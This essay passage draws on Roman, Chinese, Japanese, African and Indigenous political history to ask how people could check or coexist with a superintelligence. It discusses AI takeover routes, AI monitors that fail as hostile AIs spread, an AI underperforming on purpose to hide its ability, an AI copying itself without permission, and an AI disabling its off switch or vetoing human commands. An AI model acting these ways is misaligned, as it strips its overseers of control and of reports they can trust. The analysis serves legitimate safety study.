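The Romans also had a way to give one man almost unlimited power temporarily. In an emergency, one of the two consuls who led the state named a *dictator*, usually on the Senate's advice. The dictator had a fixed task, such as fighting a particular war or holding an election, and the other magistrates had to obey him. He left office when he finished the task, or after six months at most.

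The most famous dictator was Cincinnatus. According to Roman tradition, messengers found him ploughing his field in 458 BC and asked him to rescue a trapped army. He won the battle, resigned after sixteen days and went back to his farm. Roman historians wrote this down centuries later and may have embellished it, but for about three hundred years dictators did generally give up power.

Sulla broke both limits. After he won a civil war in 82 BC, a new law made him dictator, with no end date, to write laws and reorganise the state. He had many of his opponents killed. He resigned a few years later, but only because he chose to. Julius Caesar was dictator for eleven days in 49 BC, was later appointed for a year and then for ten years, and became dictator for life early in 44 BC. A group of senators murdered him within weeks.

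The six-month limit on a Roman dictator's power worked while he depended on people who would stop obeying him when it ran out. Early dictators led farmers who wanted to go home for the harvest. Sulla's soldiers relied on him for land and pay, so they had good reason to stay loyal regardless of the law. An AI with emergency powers over, say, a country's electricity grid would be in the early dictators' position only if it needed human engineers who would walk out when its mandate expired.

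Lucas Assis, an independent researcher, has designed a modern version of the Roman dictatorship that "does not depend on the character of the agent who holds it". Candidates take part in simulated war games, and an oversight body approves their profiles without knowing who they are. A sealed list holds between 7 and 20 candidates, including at least one AI if any AI has valid standing under the constitution. In a crisis, two-thirds of the oversight body and two-thirds of a second body must vote to activate a candidate, and everyone who votes in favour immediately gives up their posts until the outcome is clear. That should stop people from declaring emergencies lightly. But these voting rules only make a dictator harder to appoint, and the Romans' trouble was with dictators who wouldn't leave.

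The essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* compares a superintelligence with Caesar. His legions and popularity left senators to choose between accepting his rule and risking civil war. They finally resorted to assassination, a crude form of override, but it did not restore the republic. Civil war followed, and Caesar's heir Augustus became the first emperor. A superintelligence with copies in many places might have no single point to attack.

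### A servant that became a ruler

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* also compares AI with the British East India Company, which started as a trading firm and ended up governing much of India. According to the essay, an AI brought in to manage trade or finance could take over in the same gradual way.

In 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II made the East India Company his tax collector in Bengal and two neighbouring regions, in return for a yearly payment. The Company was now formally his official, but he relied on it for money and hoped it would help him return to Delhi, his capital. Within about seven years it had stopped paying him, and in 1803 its army took Delhi. It kept issuing coins in the emperor's name for decades because the public still respected his authority.

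David Duvenaud asked Robert Wiblin a related question about kings, who began with absolute power and ended up as figureheads. In Bengal, the decisive change came before the emperor signed anything, when the East India Company defeated his army and his allies' armies at Buxar in 1764. After that he was hardly free to refuse. The case is therefore an imperfect example of a servant turning on his master, and a better example of how long a ruler's name can stay on the coins after someone else has taken over the government. Ministers could similarly go on signing an AI's decisions for years after losing the power to reject them.

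## How Chinese traditions change the analysis

Philosophers in ancient China often wrote about rulers who were less able than their ministers. Most thrones were hereditary, so a king of ordinary ability might depend on ministers who knew far more about law, war and money. Many of the philosophers were ministers or hoped to be. Pines (2013), in *Submerged by Absolute Power*, explains that thinkers of the Warring States period (453–221 BC), when rival kingdoms fought for control of China, disagreed about most things but agreed that only a strong monarch could keep order. Like Aristotle, they took unequal power for granted, and they argued about what rulers and ministers owed each other and how each could guard against a bad partner.

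### Unequal roles with duties on both sides

Sparrow's argument against a kind AI master assumes that people should have no master at all, which Confucians don't accept. They think relationships partly make people who they are, so someone who stopped being a daughter, teacher or friend would not be the same person. *Just Hierarchy and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu, 2023) lists the five relationships that matter most to Confucians: parent and child, husband and wife, older and younger siblings, ruler and minister, and friends. Most of these are unequal, but both sides have duties. A father has to care for his son and teach him, and the son has to respect his father and tell him when he is wrong. On this view, a hierarchy becomes objectionable when the stronger side neglects its duties.

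The Confucian philosopher Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BC, said that feeding someone without loving him is treating him like a pig, and that loving him without respecting him is keeping him like a tame animal. Confucius had made a similar remark about adult children who think it is enough to feed their parents, since people feed their dogs and horses too. A Confucian could therefore agree with Sparrow that people shouldn't become an AI's pets. But while Sparrow objects to the owner's power, a Confucian would object that nobody respects a pet or expects anything important of it.

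The Confucian complaint also covers cases that Sparrow's misses. Suppose a perfectly obedient AI brought up everyone's children, nursed their parents and settled their quarrels. It would dominate nobody, but people would hardly be parents, daughters or neighbours any more. Conversely, a Confucian might accept an AI that ranked above people if it respected them, listened to them and left these roles to them.

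Talk of duties could be used to excuse domination. For centuries, Chinese husbands had duties to their wives, but a wife could do little if her husband ignored them. Zhu discusses a similar worry, that Confucian ethics can reinforce oppressive roles and be used to punish people who don't fit them. The political theorist Daniel Bell, who defends some hierarchies, answers that more basic moral principles must limit what a role can demand. That is sensible, but somebody also has to enforce those principles against the stronger side, and roles alone don't provide an enforcer.

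### Bell's tests for machines

In *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, Bell (2026) judges machines by two ideals. The Confucian ideal is a life of humane and harmonious relationships, starting with the family. The communist ideal, from Marx, is a life of creative work while machines do the necessary labour.

| Machine | Confucian test | Communist test |
|---|---|---|
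| Self-driving car | Good if passengers use the time to talk to people they love | Good if they use it to write or paint |
| Robot carer | Good if it gives elderly or disabled people more time with their families; bad if they come to think it loves them | Good if it helps them do something creative, such as cooking a magnificent meal |
| AI teacher | Second best, for places without enough human teachers | Good if it helps students create, but not if it discourages them |

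Bell suggests making care robots ugly so that patients don't become attached to them. The tests are useful because they cover a machine's effect on relationships between people, which a company measuring customer satisfaction might never notice. But they depend on people still being able to decide which machines to have.

Bell wants people to stay firmly in charge of more advanced AI. He told the Center on National Security (2020) that machines are there to serve people and that advanced AI might instead make people its slaves. *Just Hierarchy* (2020), which he wrote with Pei Wang, argues that keeping people in charge may eventually require a strong organisation that represents the large majority. In *Daniel A Bell replies*, his response to a reviewer of the book, he says this could mean a government like that of the Chinese Communist Party. He adds that the party has the moral standing to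 lead such an effort only if it is committed to a society in which machines do most of the necessary work and people are free to create. However, he doesn't say who could remove the party if it abandoned that commitment, and a government strong enough to contain a superintelligence would be well placed to use one against its own citizens.

In *Angle Reviews Bell and Wang, Just Hierarchy*, Angle thinks Bell and Wang's approach relies too much on modern ideas and too little on older Chinese ones. He prefers to start from Zhang Zai, an eleventh-century Confucian who called heaven his father, earth his mother and all things his companions. People would then think of their relations with other beings as degrees of kinship, with care and learning on both sides. This would suit AIs that turned out to have interests of their own. It would also give people a reason to expect care from a stronger AI,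 although relatives don't always care for each other.

### Choosing a worthy ruler

Confucians wanted the worthiest people to govern. Their favourite example was the legendary emperor Yao, who passed over his own son in favour of Shun, a man of humble birth and outstanding virtue. This resembles the Western case for guardianship, but Mencius added two conditions. First, Shun worked under Yao for 28 years before he took over. Second, Yao could only recommend Shun, because an emperor has no right to give the empire away. Mencius said that Heaven chose Shun and showed its choice through the people, who took their disputes to him and not to Yao's son.

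In about 316 BC, Kuai, king of the northern state of Yan, tried to copy the legendary ruler Yao by giving his throne to his chief minister, Zizhi. According to the traditional story, a courtier had told Kuai that Zizhi was bound to refuse, so Kuai would look as generous as Yao without losing anything. Zizhi accepted, and within a few years there was a civil war and the neighbouring state of Qi invaded. Mencius thought that Kuai had no right to give Yan away and that Zizhi had no right to take it.

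Mencius's argument implies that even a legitimate government that handed authority to a superintelligence would be giving away something it didn't own. He would probably be more open to an AI that had served for decades and that people then freely turned to. But 28 years of good service is weaker evidence about an AI that might behave well only until it had power.

People also have to recognise who is worthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy* describes the Confucian method of doing this as relying on a person's reputation among his peers. It quotes an objection from the *Book of Lord Shang*, a text of the rival Legalist school, that the people who call a man worthy are his own partisans. An AI's reputation for goodness could likewise come mostly from the company selling it and from other AIs.

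### Telling the ruler he is wrong

A Confucian minister had a duty to *remonstrate*, which means telling the ruler openly that he is making a mistake. When a student asked how to serve a ruler, Confucius said not to deceive him but to stand up to him. If people are the rulers and AI is the minister, the minister's role is close to what Anthropic asks of Claude, which may object and refuse but may not lie or sabotage.

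If the AI ruled, people would have to remonstrate with it, and that works only with a ruler who listens. The Tang emperor Taizong, who reigned from 626 to 649, let his minister Wei Zheng criticise him for years and often changed his mind. In 1566 another official, Hai Rui, bought a coffin before accusing the Jiajing emperor of neglecting the government. The emperor jailed him, and Hai was released only because the emperor died. A superintelligence might be less vain than either emperor. But Wei Zheng was useful because he saw things Taizong had missed, and people might have little to tell a superintelligence except how it felt to live under its policies.

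Mencius also told the king of Qi that ministers from the royal family should warn a ruler about serious faults and replace him if he repeatedly ignored them. Other ministers should resign if they were ignored. Mencius defended the rebels who had killed the last king of the Shang dynasty. He argued that a king who failed his people badly enough was no longer really a king, so the rebels had punished a mere fellow and had not murdered a ruler.

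Mencius therefore agrees with Pettit that people sometimes need more than a ruler's goodwill, though he would have them act only after a ruler had failed. But the royal relatives he thought could depose a ruler had followers, wealth and another prince to put on the throne. People living under a superintelligence might have no way to remove it, even if his doctrine permitted them to. To use the doctrine, they would have to preserve a way to remove the AI while it was still ruling well, when doing so would seem least necessary.

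### Han Fei's advice to mediocre rulers

Han Fei (d. 233 BC) was the most important of the Legalists, who wanted to govern by impersonal rules where Confucians relied on virtue. He thought it was foolish to wait for a good ruler, because sages and monsters each appear once in a thousand generations, and argued that a state should have a system that works with an average king. He also expected ministers to be more capable than the king and to want his throne. His writing therefore challenges the assumption that people can control an agent only if they are roughly as clever as it is.

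In *The Two Handles*, a chapter of the book that bears his name, Han Fei says that a ruler controls ministers with two handles, punishment and reward, and must never let anyone else hold either. He tells of a minister in the state of Song who offered to take over the unpopular job of punishing people and leave his lord the pleasant one of rewarding them. The lord agreed, everyone came to fear the minister, and he soon controlled the state. An AI that decided whose benefits to stop and which officials to investigate would hold the handle of punishment, even if a human minister signed every order.

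The ruler was to use the handles as follows:

1. A minister says what he will achieve.
2. The ruler gives him that task.
3. The ruler compares the result with the promise.
4. He rewards the minister if they match and punishes him if they don't.

The ruler doesn't have to understand how the minister did the work. Han Fei also wanted to punish ministers who did more than their office allowed. In his example, a marquis fell asleep drunk, and the keeper of his hat put a robe over him so he wouldn't get cold. When the marquis woke up, he punished the keeper of the robe for neglecting his job and the keeper of the hat for doing someone else's. The punishment is harsh, but it follows the same principle as Microsoft's rule that a model may not expand the goals its operators set.

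The method works badly when the agent is much more capable than the person judging it. Suppose an AI could cut hospital waiting times from 20 weeks to eight. It promises 16, delivers 16 and gets its full reward, and nobody learns that it could have reached eight. Asking several AIs to compete for the task would help, as long as they didn't all hold back.

The ruler also needs reliable facts. Han Fei knew that ministers would embellish whatever the ruler saw and heard, and told him to rely on laws and methods instead of his own judgment. But as Pines points out, Han Fei never explains who would supply the information. He also told rulers to hide their likes and dislikes so that ministers couldn't exploit them, which would be hard to do with an AI that reads all the ruler's messages. He told rulers to stay out of daily business too, and a ruler who followed his advice perfectly might have little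 left to do. The historian A. C. Graham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that Han Fei's ruler "has no functions which could not be performed by an elementary computer", and asked whether the ministers really do the ruling.

Pines notes that subordinates murdered only six rulers in the Warring States period, compared with well over fifty in the period before it. Han Fei may have exaggerated the danger to rulers in his warnings, or better-run governments may already have made murder harder to get away with.

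Watson recounts that the king of Qin welcomed Han Fei as an envoy, then jailed him at a minister's urging, and that Han Fei killed himself in prison. Qin went on to unify China in 221 BC with methods much like those Han Fei had recommended. Fourteen years later, according to the traditional history, its chief minister Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. The young emperor laughed, but many officials were too frightened to contradict Zhao, and he punished those who did. Zhao had already persuaded the emperor to stay out of sight in the palace, which sounded like good Legalist advice, and later that year he forced him to kill himself. The emperor's formal right to reward and punish didn't protect him, because Zhao controlled what he heard.

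### The Daoist case against optimising everything

Daoists distrusted both virtuous officials and strict laws. Their best-known idea is *wuwei*, often translated as "non-action". It means acting without forcing people and things to fit a plan, rather than doing nothing. The *Laozi*, the oldest Daoist classic, warns that more prohibitions make people poorer and more laws produce more robbers. It says that people will put themselves in order if the ruler leaves them alone.

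D'Ambrosio (2025), in *A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises*, gives a modern example of a plan that backfired. The economist Joshua Gans rewarded his daughter with sweets each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, so she made him drink more water. Han Fei would presumably have looked for a better rule, whereas a Daoist would doubt that any set of rewards could capture what Gans wanted, which was for his daughter to be a good sister.

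Guardianship assumes that a ruler who knows more should usually decide more. The Daoists D'Ambrosio describes reject this because they don't think anyone can write down a complete account of what is good. They also think that choosing some things to maximise makes everything else seem worthless. The *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, tells of a marquis who loved a seabird and entertained it as he would have liked to be entertained himself, with wine, music and the finest meat. The bird was too upset to eat and died after three days.

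A defender of AI rule could fairly reply to the story that a superintelligence would know what seabirds eat. D'Ambrosio makes another point that is harder to answer. When Netflix recommends a film, it predicts what you will choose after seeing the recommendation, so the recommendation helps make the prediction true. An AI that arranged a whole society could do this on a much larger scale. It might predict people's wishes perfectly because it had shaped them, so its success would be poor evidence that it had understood them.

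A Daoist superintelligence would do as little as it could. The *Laozi* says that people barely know the best ruler exists, and that when the work is done they say they did it themselves. Such an AI would resemble Tegmark's protector god, except that it would intervene rarely rather than hide its interventions. People would have less to complain about than under an AI that managed everything. But the restraint would still be the AI's choice, and *wuwei* (non-action) gives no clear rule for when to step in, so a ruler could let many people die by waiting for a famine to end on its own.

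The *Zhuangzi* also makes a clearer case against captivity than the *Laozi*. Its marsh pheasant walks ten steps for each peck of food and still doesn't want to be fed in a cage. The *Laozi* advises rulers to empty people's minds, fill their bellies and keep them free of knowledge and desires, which would suit an AI that kept humans comfortable in captivity. D'Ambrosio sensibly treats these books as prompts for reflection, since they contain nothing about AI.

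### Why some Chinese philosophers are calmer

Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center, thinks these traditions help explain why there has been less panic about AI in China than in the West. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song observes that Confucians, Daoists and Buddhists don't place human beings at the top of the universe. Daoists have long believed in immortals, so a digital being could be one more kind of superior creature. All three traditions also treat constant change as normal. Song also gives a simpler reason, that many Chinese philosophers weren't convinced machines would surpass people.

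That doubt was a forecast, and it becomes a weaker reason for calm as AI grows more capable. The belief that people were never supreme should last longer. It answers Vallor's worry that people will think less of themselves if machines outdo them, because someone who never thought humans were the highest beings has less pride to lose. Unlike the immortals, though, an AI could compete with people for land and electricity, and the belief offers no protection against that.

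The calm is far from universal. Song reports that Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly threaten the family duties at the centre of their ethics. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that in 2015 the computer scientist Huang Tiejun saw no fundamental barrier to a machine that surpassed the human brain. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued for putting safety first in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026).

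In *Social order in age of artificial intelligence*, Zheng (2025) fears that people will damage their own intelligence by misusing AI tools, and that AI will become the sheepdog of a herded society, a darker picture than Minsky's pets. A sheepdog works for a shepherd, so it also matters who owns the AI. Zheng partly blames the concentration of the technology in a few hands and wants government to lead in fixing this, but a government could also use AI to herd people.

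Ancient Chinese schools disagreed sharply about whether rulers should honour the worthy. Confucians said they should, the *Laozi* advised against it, and Han Fei thought most people called worthy were frauds. Anyone who says that "Chinese thought" favours a particular policy on superintelligence has chosen one of these schools and left out those that disagreed with it.

### Zhao Tingyang's self-destruct device

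Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is among the Chinese thinkers most worried about AI. Zhao (2019) argues that AI will become dangerous when it is aware of itself and can rewrite its own rules, however capable it already is. He thinks it would be most dangerous if it learned human desires, emotions and values, which he considers the cause of all human hostility. He would therefore prefer an AI that wanted nothing, contrary to the usual hope of making AI safe by teaching it to share our values. He compares the problem to the Monkey King, a rebel in a classic Chinese novel whom the gods couldn't control and who stopped being a threat only when he became a Buddha.

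Zhao is right that human values include cruelty and ambition, but an AI can be dangerous without human emotions. The coffee-fetching robot has a reason to disable its off switch even though it feels no pride or hatred, and any useful AI has to pursue some goal.

In *The Bostrom of China?*, Ding summarises Zhao's conditions for living with a superintelligence. Energy would have to be almost unlimited, so that people and AIs didn't compete for it. The AI would also contain a kind of bomb that would destroy it if it tried to change its own programming. Zhao named this device after Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Zhao hoped an AI might similarly have a weak point it could never reason its way around.

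Gödel's theorem doesn't show that such a bomb is possible. An AI wouldn't have to prove anything to escape the bomb, because it could leave its own program alone and build a successor without one. The bomb also wouldn't go off if the AI gained power by trade or persuasion. Zhao himself saw that an AI might find a way around the bomb, or that a fault might set it off after people had come to depend on the AI for survival. He concluded that the only safe course was to ban AI that could reflect on its own rules and change them.

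Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, says that the proposer of this "Gödel bomb" has since abandoned the idea. Yang would instead make treating humans as ends the superintelligence's supreme principle. If people ordered it to shut down, it would do so without trying to talk them out of it or copying itself. This is stricter than most rules against resisting shutdown because it also excludes persuasion, but it relies on the AI having learned the principle properly.

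### A world order without outsiders

Tingyang Zhao thinks no technical device will be enough without a new kind of politics. If two countries are racing to build a superintelligence, each may have good reason to continue even though both would be safer if they stopped. He proposes a world system based on *tianxia*, or "all under heaven", an idea he traces to the Zhou dynasty about three thousand years ago. According to Zhou's *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, this system would include everyone and use its global authority to limit high-risk technology.

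Countries in Zhao's system would put reducing harm to each other ahead of their own gain. Zhao also wants a stricter test of progress than economists normally use. If an AI made its owners richer by 100 and left everyone else where they were, economists would call this a Pareto improvement, because somebody gains and nobody loses. Under Zhao's *Confucian improvement*, a change counts as progress only if everyone gains. This is a good principle for a world in which AI might leave most people with nothing to bargain with, though a change that gave the owners 99 and everyone else 1 would still pass.

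The system's great strength is that its authority could stop any government or company from building a superintelligence. The main objection is that such an authority would itself be a singleton, and because tianxia has no outside, nobody could escape it if it turned bad. Confucian officials could remonstrate with it, but Zhao's principles don't say who could remove it. Some critics, including the political scientist William Callahan, also suspect that tianxia would in practice mean a world order with China at the top.

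Zhao has become more cautious about solutions. In a comment on a new book by Yang, published by Fudan University (2026), he writes that every strategy for dealing with superintelligence has shortcomings and may prove ineffective. A world government is probably the hardest of these strategies to achieve in time. A treaty limited to superintelligence would require governments to give up much less, and its enforcement body would need far less power over everyone else.

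## How Japanese, African and Indigenous ideas change the analysis

Most writers on superintelligence start by asking who would control whom. Some Japanese, African and Indigenous writers first ask what people and AIs are to each other. Their answers include partners in an ecosystem, members of one community, and relatives. Each relation brings duties, as a brother has duties to his sister whichever of them is stronger. A problem arises when the stronger party neglects its duties, and the history of colonised peoples offers some evidence about what happens then.

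### Yamakawa's ecosystem

Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher in Tokyo, described his preferred future in an interview (Future of Life Institute, *Full Transcript*, 2017). Technologically enhanced people and many public AIs would form an "ecosystem of shared intelligent agents". Nobody could fully understand it, but people would steer its basic direction and everyone would share its wealth. He linked Japan's ease with robots to the belief that spirits, or *kami*, live in all things.

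By 2025 Yamakawa no longer expected human control to last. *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, which he launched that June, calls on humans and AIs to "live in symbiosis and flourish together". Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* summarises his plan for getting there:

- Researchers would guide AIs to develop ethics of their own that favour people.
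- An "AI immune system" would have AIs watch for rogue AIs and restrain them.
- People and AIs would sign a treaty for mutual benefit and joint defence.
- Decentralised human groups that AIs trusted would help lead a move from human government to shared government, and then to government by AIs.

The last step makes this a form of handover, so people's safety would depend on why the AIs kept to the arrangement. Inoue says they would do so to protect a network they depended on.

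*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a simple model to test the hope that people and AI will keep benefiting each other. An AI that doesn't care about people will give them, at most, what their cooperation is worth to it. If it would lose 30% of its output without them, it will leave them no more than 30% of the resources. Suppose AI has made resources ten times as productive, so people need 10% of them to live as well as they did before AI. Trade can give them that much only while the AI would lose more than 10% of its output without them. If better robots cut that loss to 5%, people will be worse off than if AI had never existed, and if the loss falls to zero, trade will get them nothing.

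People could do badly even before then. An AI in a strong bargaining position would give them only enough to keep them working, and if several groups could supply the same thing, it could play them off against each other. Biology has similar cases. Nearly all complex cells contain mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria, but the microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work.

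Inoue's argument therefore holds for AIs that need people, but the manifesto is meant for a time when AIs may not need them. Asked what people could offer AIs, Yamakawa suggested that AIs could learn from the robustness that biological societies have built up over long periods. But an AI could study that once and then no longer need people. A commenter who defends the manifesto reports that Yamakawa accepts that people could offer little to an all-powerful superintelligence.

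Yamakawa (2025), in *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"*, also assumes that advanced AI may converge on benevolent values under certain conditions, partly because human efforts would otherwise be futile. That is a good reason to work towards convergence, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true. Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Machine Ethics*, say plainly that they hope for this convergence but that nothing guarantees it.

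Another option is to create the dependence artificially. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) suggests making AIs' ability to spread depend heavily on people, but predicts that evolutionary pressure would work against this. An AI that found a way to copy itself without permission would soon outnumber AIs that copied themselves only with permission.

### Whether an AI immune system would work

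The immune system is the part of Yamakawa's plan most like a working check, because it could protect people who had nothing to trade. Mohseni's model shows when it would fail. In one example, well-behaved AIs leave 20% of their resources to people, while hostile ones leave nothing and so grow faster. Other AIs act as monitors and confiscate everything from any hostile AI they catch. As hostile AIs spread, some of the monitors are hostile too and stop reporting. Past a certain point, the hostile AIs take over.

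| Chance of catching a hostile AI while all monitors are loyal | Share of hostile AIs beyond which they take over |
|---|---|
| 80% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 20% | Any at all |

The chance of catching a hostile AI would probably fall as AIs got better at hiding their actions. The system could therefore go from safe to useless without anyone changing its rules. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. This is sensible, but human monitors would be outmatched, and AI monitors might share the flaws of the AIs they watched.

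An ecosystem also needs good monitoring because it contains so many agents. In 2017 Yamakawa thought the greatest danger was growth in the number of decision-makers able to destroy humanity. If 10,000 AIs each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity every year, humanity would have about an even chance of surviving 69 years.

Yamakawa's idea of success may also differ from most people's. In 2017 he said, as a "very personal view", that intelligence is what deserves to survive, and that spreading it through space in other forms would literally mean abandoning humanity. By that standard, a symbiosis might count as a success even if people were eventually no longer part of it.

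### Deguchi's "WE"

Yasuo Deguchi, a philosopher at Kyoto University, thinks that the one who acts is always "WE" rather than "I". A cyclist can't ride without a bicycle and a road, so Deguchi says that "WE" ride, and WE includes the bicycle, the road and even the stones on it. He wants people to treat AI as a fellow adventurer, like the robot heroes of Japanese comics, and considers it unjust to take all the benefits of a joint activity while leaving the AI with all the risk. He thinks AIs that became moral agents would have a right to veto human commands, and perhaps to vote.

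The veto would be a real check on people, protecting the AI from them. A superintelligence would hardly need that protection, and the veto would conflict with any rule that people must be able to switch the AI off.

Deguchi accepts that a WE can become totalitarian, hostile to outsiders and oppressive to its own members. Japan has experienced this. Wartime propaganda paired *kyōsei*, or living together, with dying together to persuade people to sacrifice themselves for the nation, though the word now refers to fair relations with minorities and with nature. As a remedy, Deguchi proposes that all members share a moral duty to make the WE less totalitarian.

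That would give the victims the same duty as their oppressors, like asking a beaten wife to share responsibility for her husband's violence. Deguchi lets responsibility for a bicycle accident vary with each member's role, and the duty to reform the WE should vary with role too. If an AI made nearly all of a society's decisions, nearly all of the duty would fall on the AI, and nobody could make it comply. Saying that "WE decided" would also make it harder to see who made the decision. Deguchi's picture of partnership is attractive, but a moral duty would not protect people from an AI that ignored it.

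### Ubuntu and a ruler who shares no life with people

*Ubuntu* is a southern African ethic, often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz has turned it into a moral theory, which *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarises. In his theory, people should respect each other's capacity to live in harmony. Harmony combines *identity*, which means sharing a way of life and thinking of oneself as part of a "we", with *solidarity*, which means caring about how others' lives go and helping them for their own sake.

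Sabelo Mhlambi, who has applied ubuntu to the governance of AI, measures personhood by someone's relations with others rather than by rationality, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. On this view, a superintelligence would gain no standing over people just by reasoning better, and it would lose any claim to be a person if it spied on them and reduced them to data. Aristotle's argument for slavery and some arguments for AI rule both rely on the premise Mhlambi rejects, that better reasoning gives someone standing over others.

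Suppose an AI governs a country very well. Hospitals have no queues and taxes are fair, but the AI makes every decision alone and has no part in anyone's life. In Metz's terms, it might show solidarity, if it really cared, but not identity. The government would serve people well, but they wouldn't belong to it. Unlike a human minister, the AI couldn't catch the disease it was managing or send a child to the school it was closing. Voters often judge ministers by whether they live with the results of their own policies.

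*Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes ubuntu as the view that actions are right when they connect people instead of separating them. An AI that left neighbours with no reason to visit each other might fail this test, much as it would fail the Confucian one. But under ubuntu, the ruler should also join the community.

But belonging to a community doesn't stop a powerful member from abusing the rest. South Africa shows that the threat of prosecution is also necessary. After apartheid, its Truth and Reconciliation Commission offered amnesty to people who fully confessed to political crimes, an approach *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) credits with helping the country heal faster. Ubuntu inspired the goal of reconciliation, but many of the guilty confessed because they otherwise faced prosecution. Prosecutors later brought few cases against people who had not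 received amnesty, and many victims felt cheated.

Other African traditions had a stronger check. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu wrote about Asante councils that talked until they reached a consensus, so a majority couldn't outvote the rest. Asante chiefs could also remove a king, as they did with Kofi Karikari in 1874, after he lost a war with Britain and took gold from the royal tombs. They succeeded because a king couldn't govern without them. An AI that could govern alone might take part in such a council and still ignore its decisions.

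### Making kin with machines

*Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018) combines Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota ideas and suggests that people should bring AIs into their circle of relatives, not treat them as tools or slaves. Its four writers stress that there is no single Indigenous philosophy and that they don't speak for their communities.

The Hawaiian part shows what kinship with something non-human involves. In the story of Hāloa, a stillborn child's body grows into the first taro plant, and his younger brother, also named Hāloa, tends it. In return, the plant feeds the brother's descendants. Hawaiians still avoid arguing at meals when poi, a food made from taro, is on the table. This respect is a daily habit that doesn't depend on the plant being able to object.

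The essay also quotes the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr., who thought that respecting other forms of life requires people to discipline themselves to act responsibly and to seek covenants with other beings "on a mutually agreeable basis". People could practise self-discipline on their own, but a covenant needs a partner that wants an agreement and keeps it.

At a dinner party, Archer Pechawis, who wrote the Cree part, raised the idea of accepting AIs as kin. Most of his guests, who came from several Native nations, opposed it, some vehemently. One later pointed out that AI had so far been an exploitative, capitalist technology. Keith Goulet, a Cree language expert, said he would accept an AI into his family but would treat it differently from a grandchild, as he would a baby giraffe. Pechawis himself fears anonymous superintelligences working for governments and companies with the values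 that led to genocide against Indigenous peoples, but he isn't afraid of a rogue AI. His concern is close to that of the critics who ask which people hold power, although he still wants AIs as relatives.

The idea of kinship with non-humans has already led to at least one working institution. The Māori tribes of New Zealand's Whanganui River regard it as an ancestor. In 2017 parliament made the river a legal person, with two guardians who can speak for it in court, one chosen by the government and the other by the tribes. The law gives the river some protection from people. A similar law might protect an AI that had interests, but it would not protect people from a superintelligence.

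### Cortés, Pizarro and AI takeover

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru show how a small force can take over a huge region. He was answering people who thought an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168. Kokotajlo thought their advantage came partly from weapons, but also from their experience of conquest and their great skill at finding allies and judging when they could break their word. An AI might likewise advise one group in a war against others and end up ruling them all.

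Critics replied that smallpox and other European diseases were mostly responsible for the conquests. Kokotajlo answered that disease hadn't helped Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the same period. But a navy could supply and defend those ports, which wasn't true of an inland empire. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that reading history books hadn't changed his overall opinion.

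Local allies explain more of the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas than cunning or disease. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of his men. Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had long kept short of salt and cotton, sheltered the survivors. Smallpox then killed the new Aztec ruler and many of his people. When Cortés took the city in 1521, well over nine-tenths of his army was Indigenous. Pizarro arrived just as an Inca civil war was ending, and peoples the Incas had conquered gave him soldiers and food.

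The Tlaxcalans saw the Spaniards as useful recruits in their own war. This supports Kokotajlo's main point, because an AI could find plenty of human groups who hate each other more than they fear it. But his three examples are all successes, and a similar expedition failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men. They had similar weapons but found no empire to capture and no lasting allies, and only four survived. A small force can win if other people help it, so refusing to help an AI is a check on its power, provided that rival groups can agree to refuse.

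### Survival and broken treaties

An account of the conquest that ends in 1521 leaves out what happened to the people who lost. Historians who read records in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, have found that some towns kept their own councils and wrote their own histories long afterwards. The Anishinaabe writer Gerald Vizenor calls this kind of active presence *survivance*, in contrast to a story about victims. Tlaxcala won self-government and relief from some taxes, and spent generations petitioning Spanish kings to keep their promises.

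This is encouraging, but Mexico's Indigenous population may have fallen by as much as nine-tenths within a century. Spain also had a reason to keep the survivors alive, because it relied on their labour and taxes. A superintelligence with robots wouldn't have that reason, so the conquest may be too hopeful a model of life after an AI takeover.

Treaties are the closest thing in this history to the bargain that Yamakawa wants. The Lakota got theirs while they were strong, after they had forced the US army to abandon its forts on a road through their hunting grounds. The 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie promised them a large reservation that included the Black Hills, and it required the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men to give up any of that land. Prospectors found gold in the hills a few years later, and in 1877 Congress took them, although only about a tenth of the men had signed.

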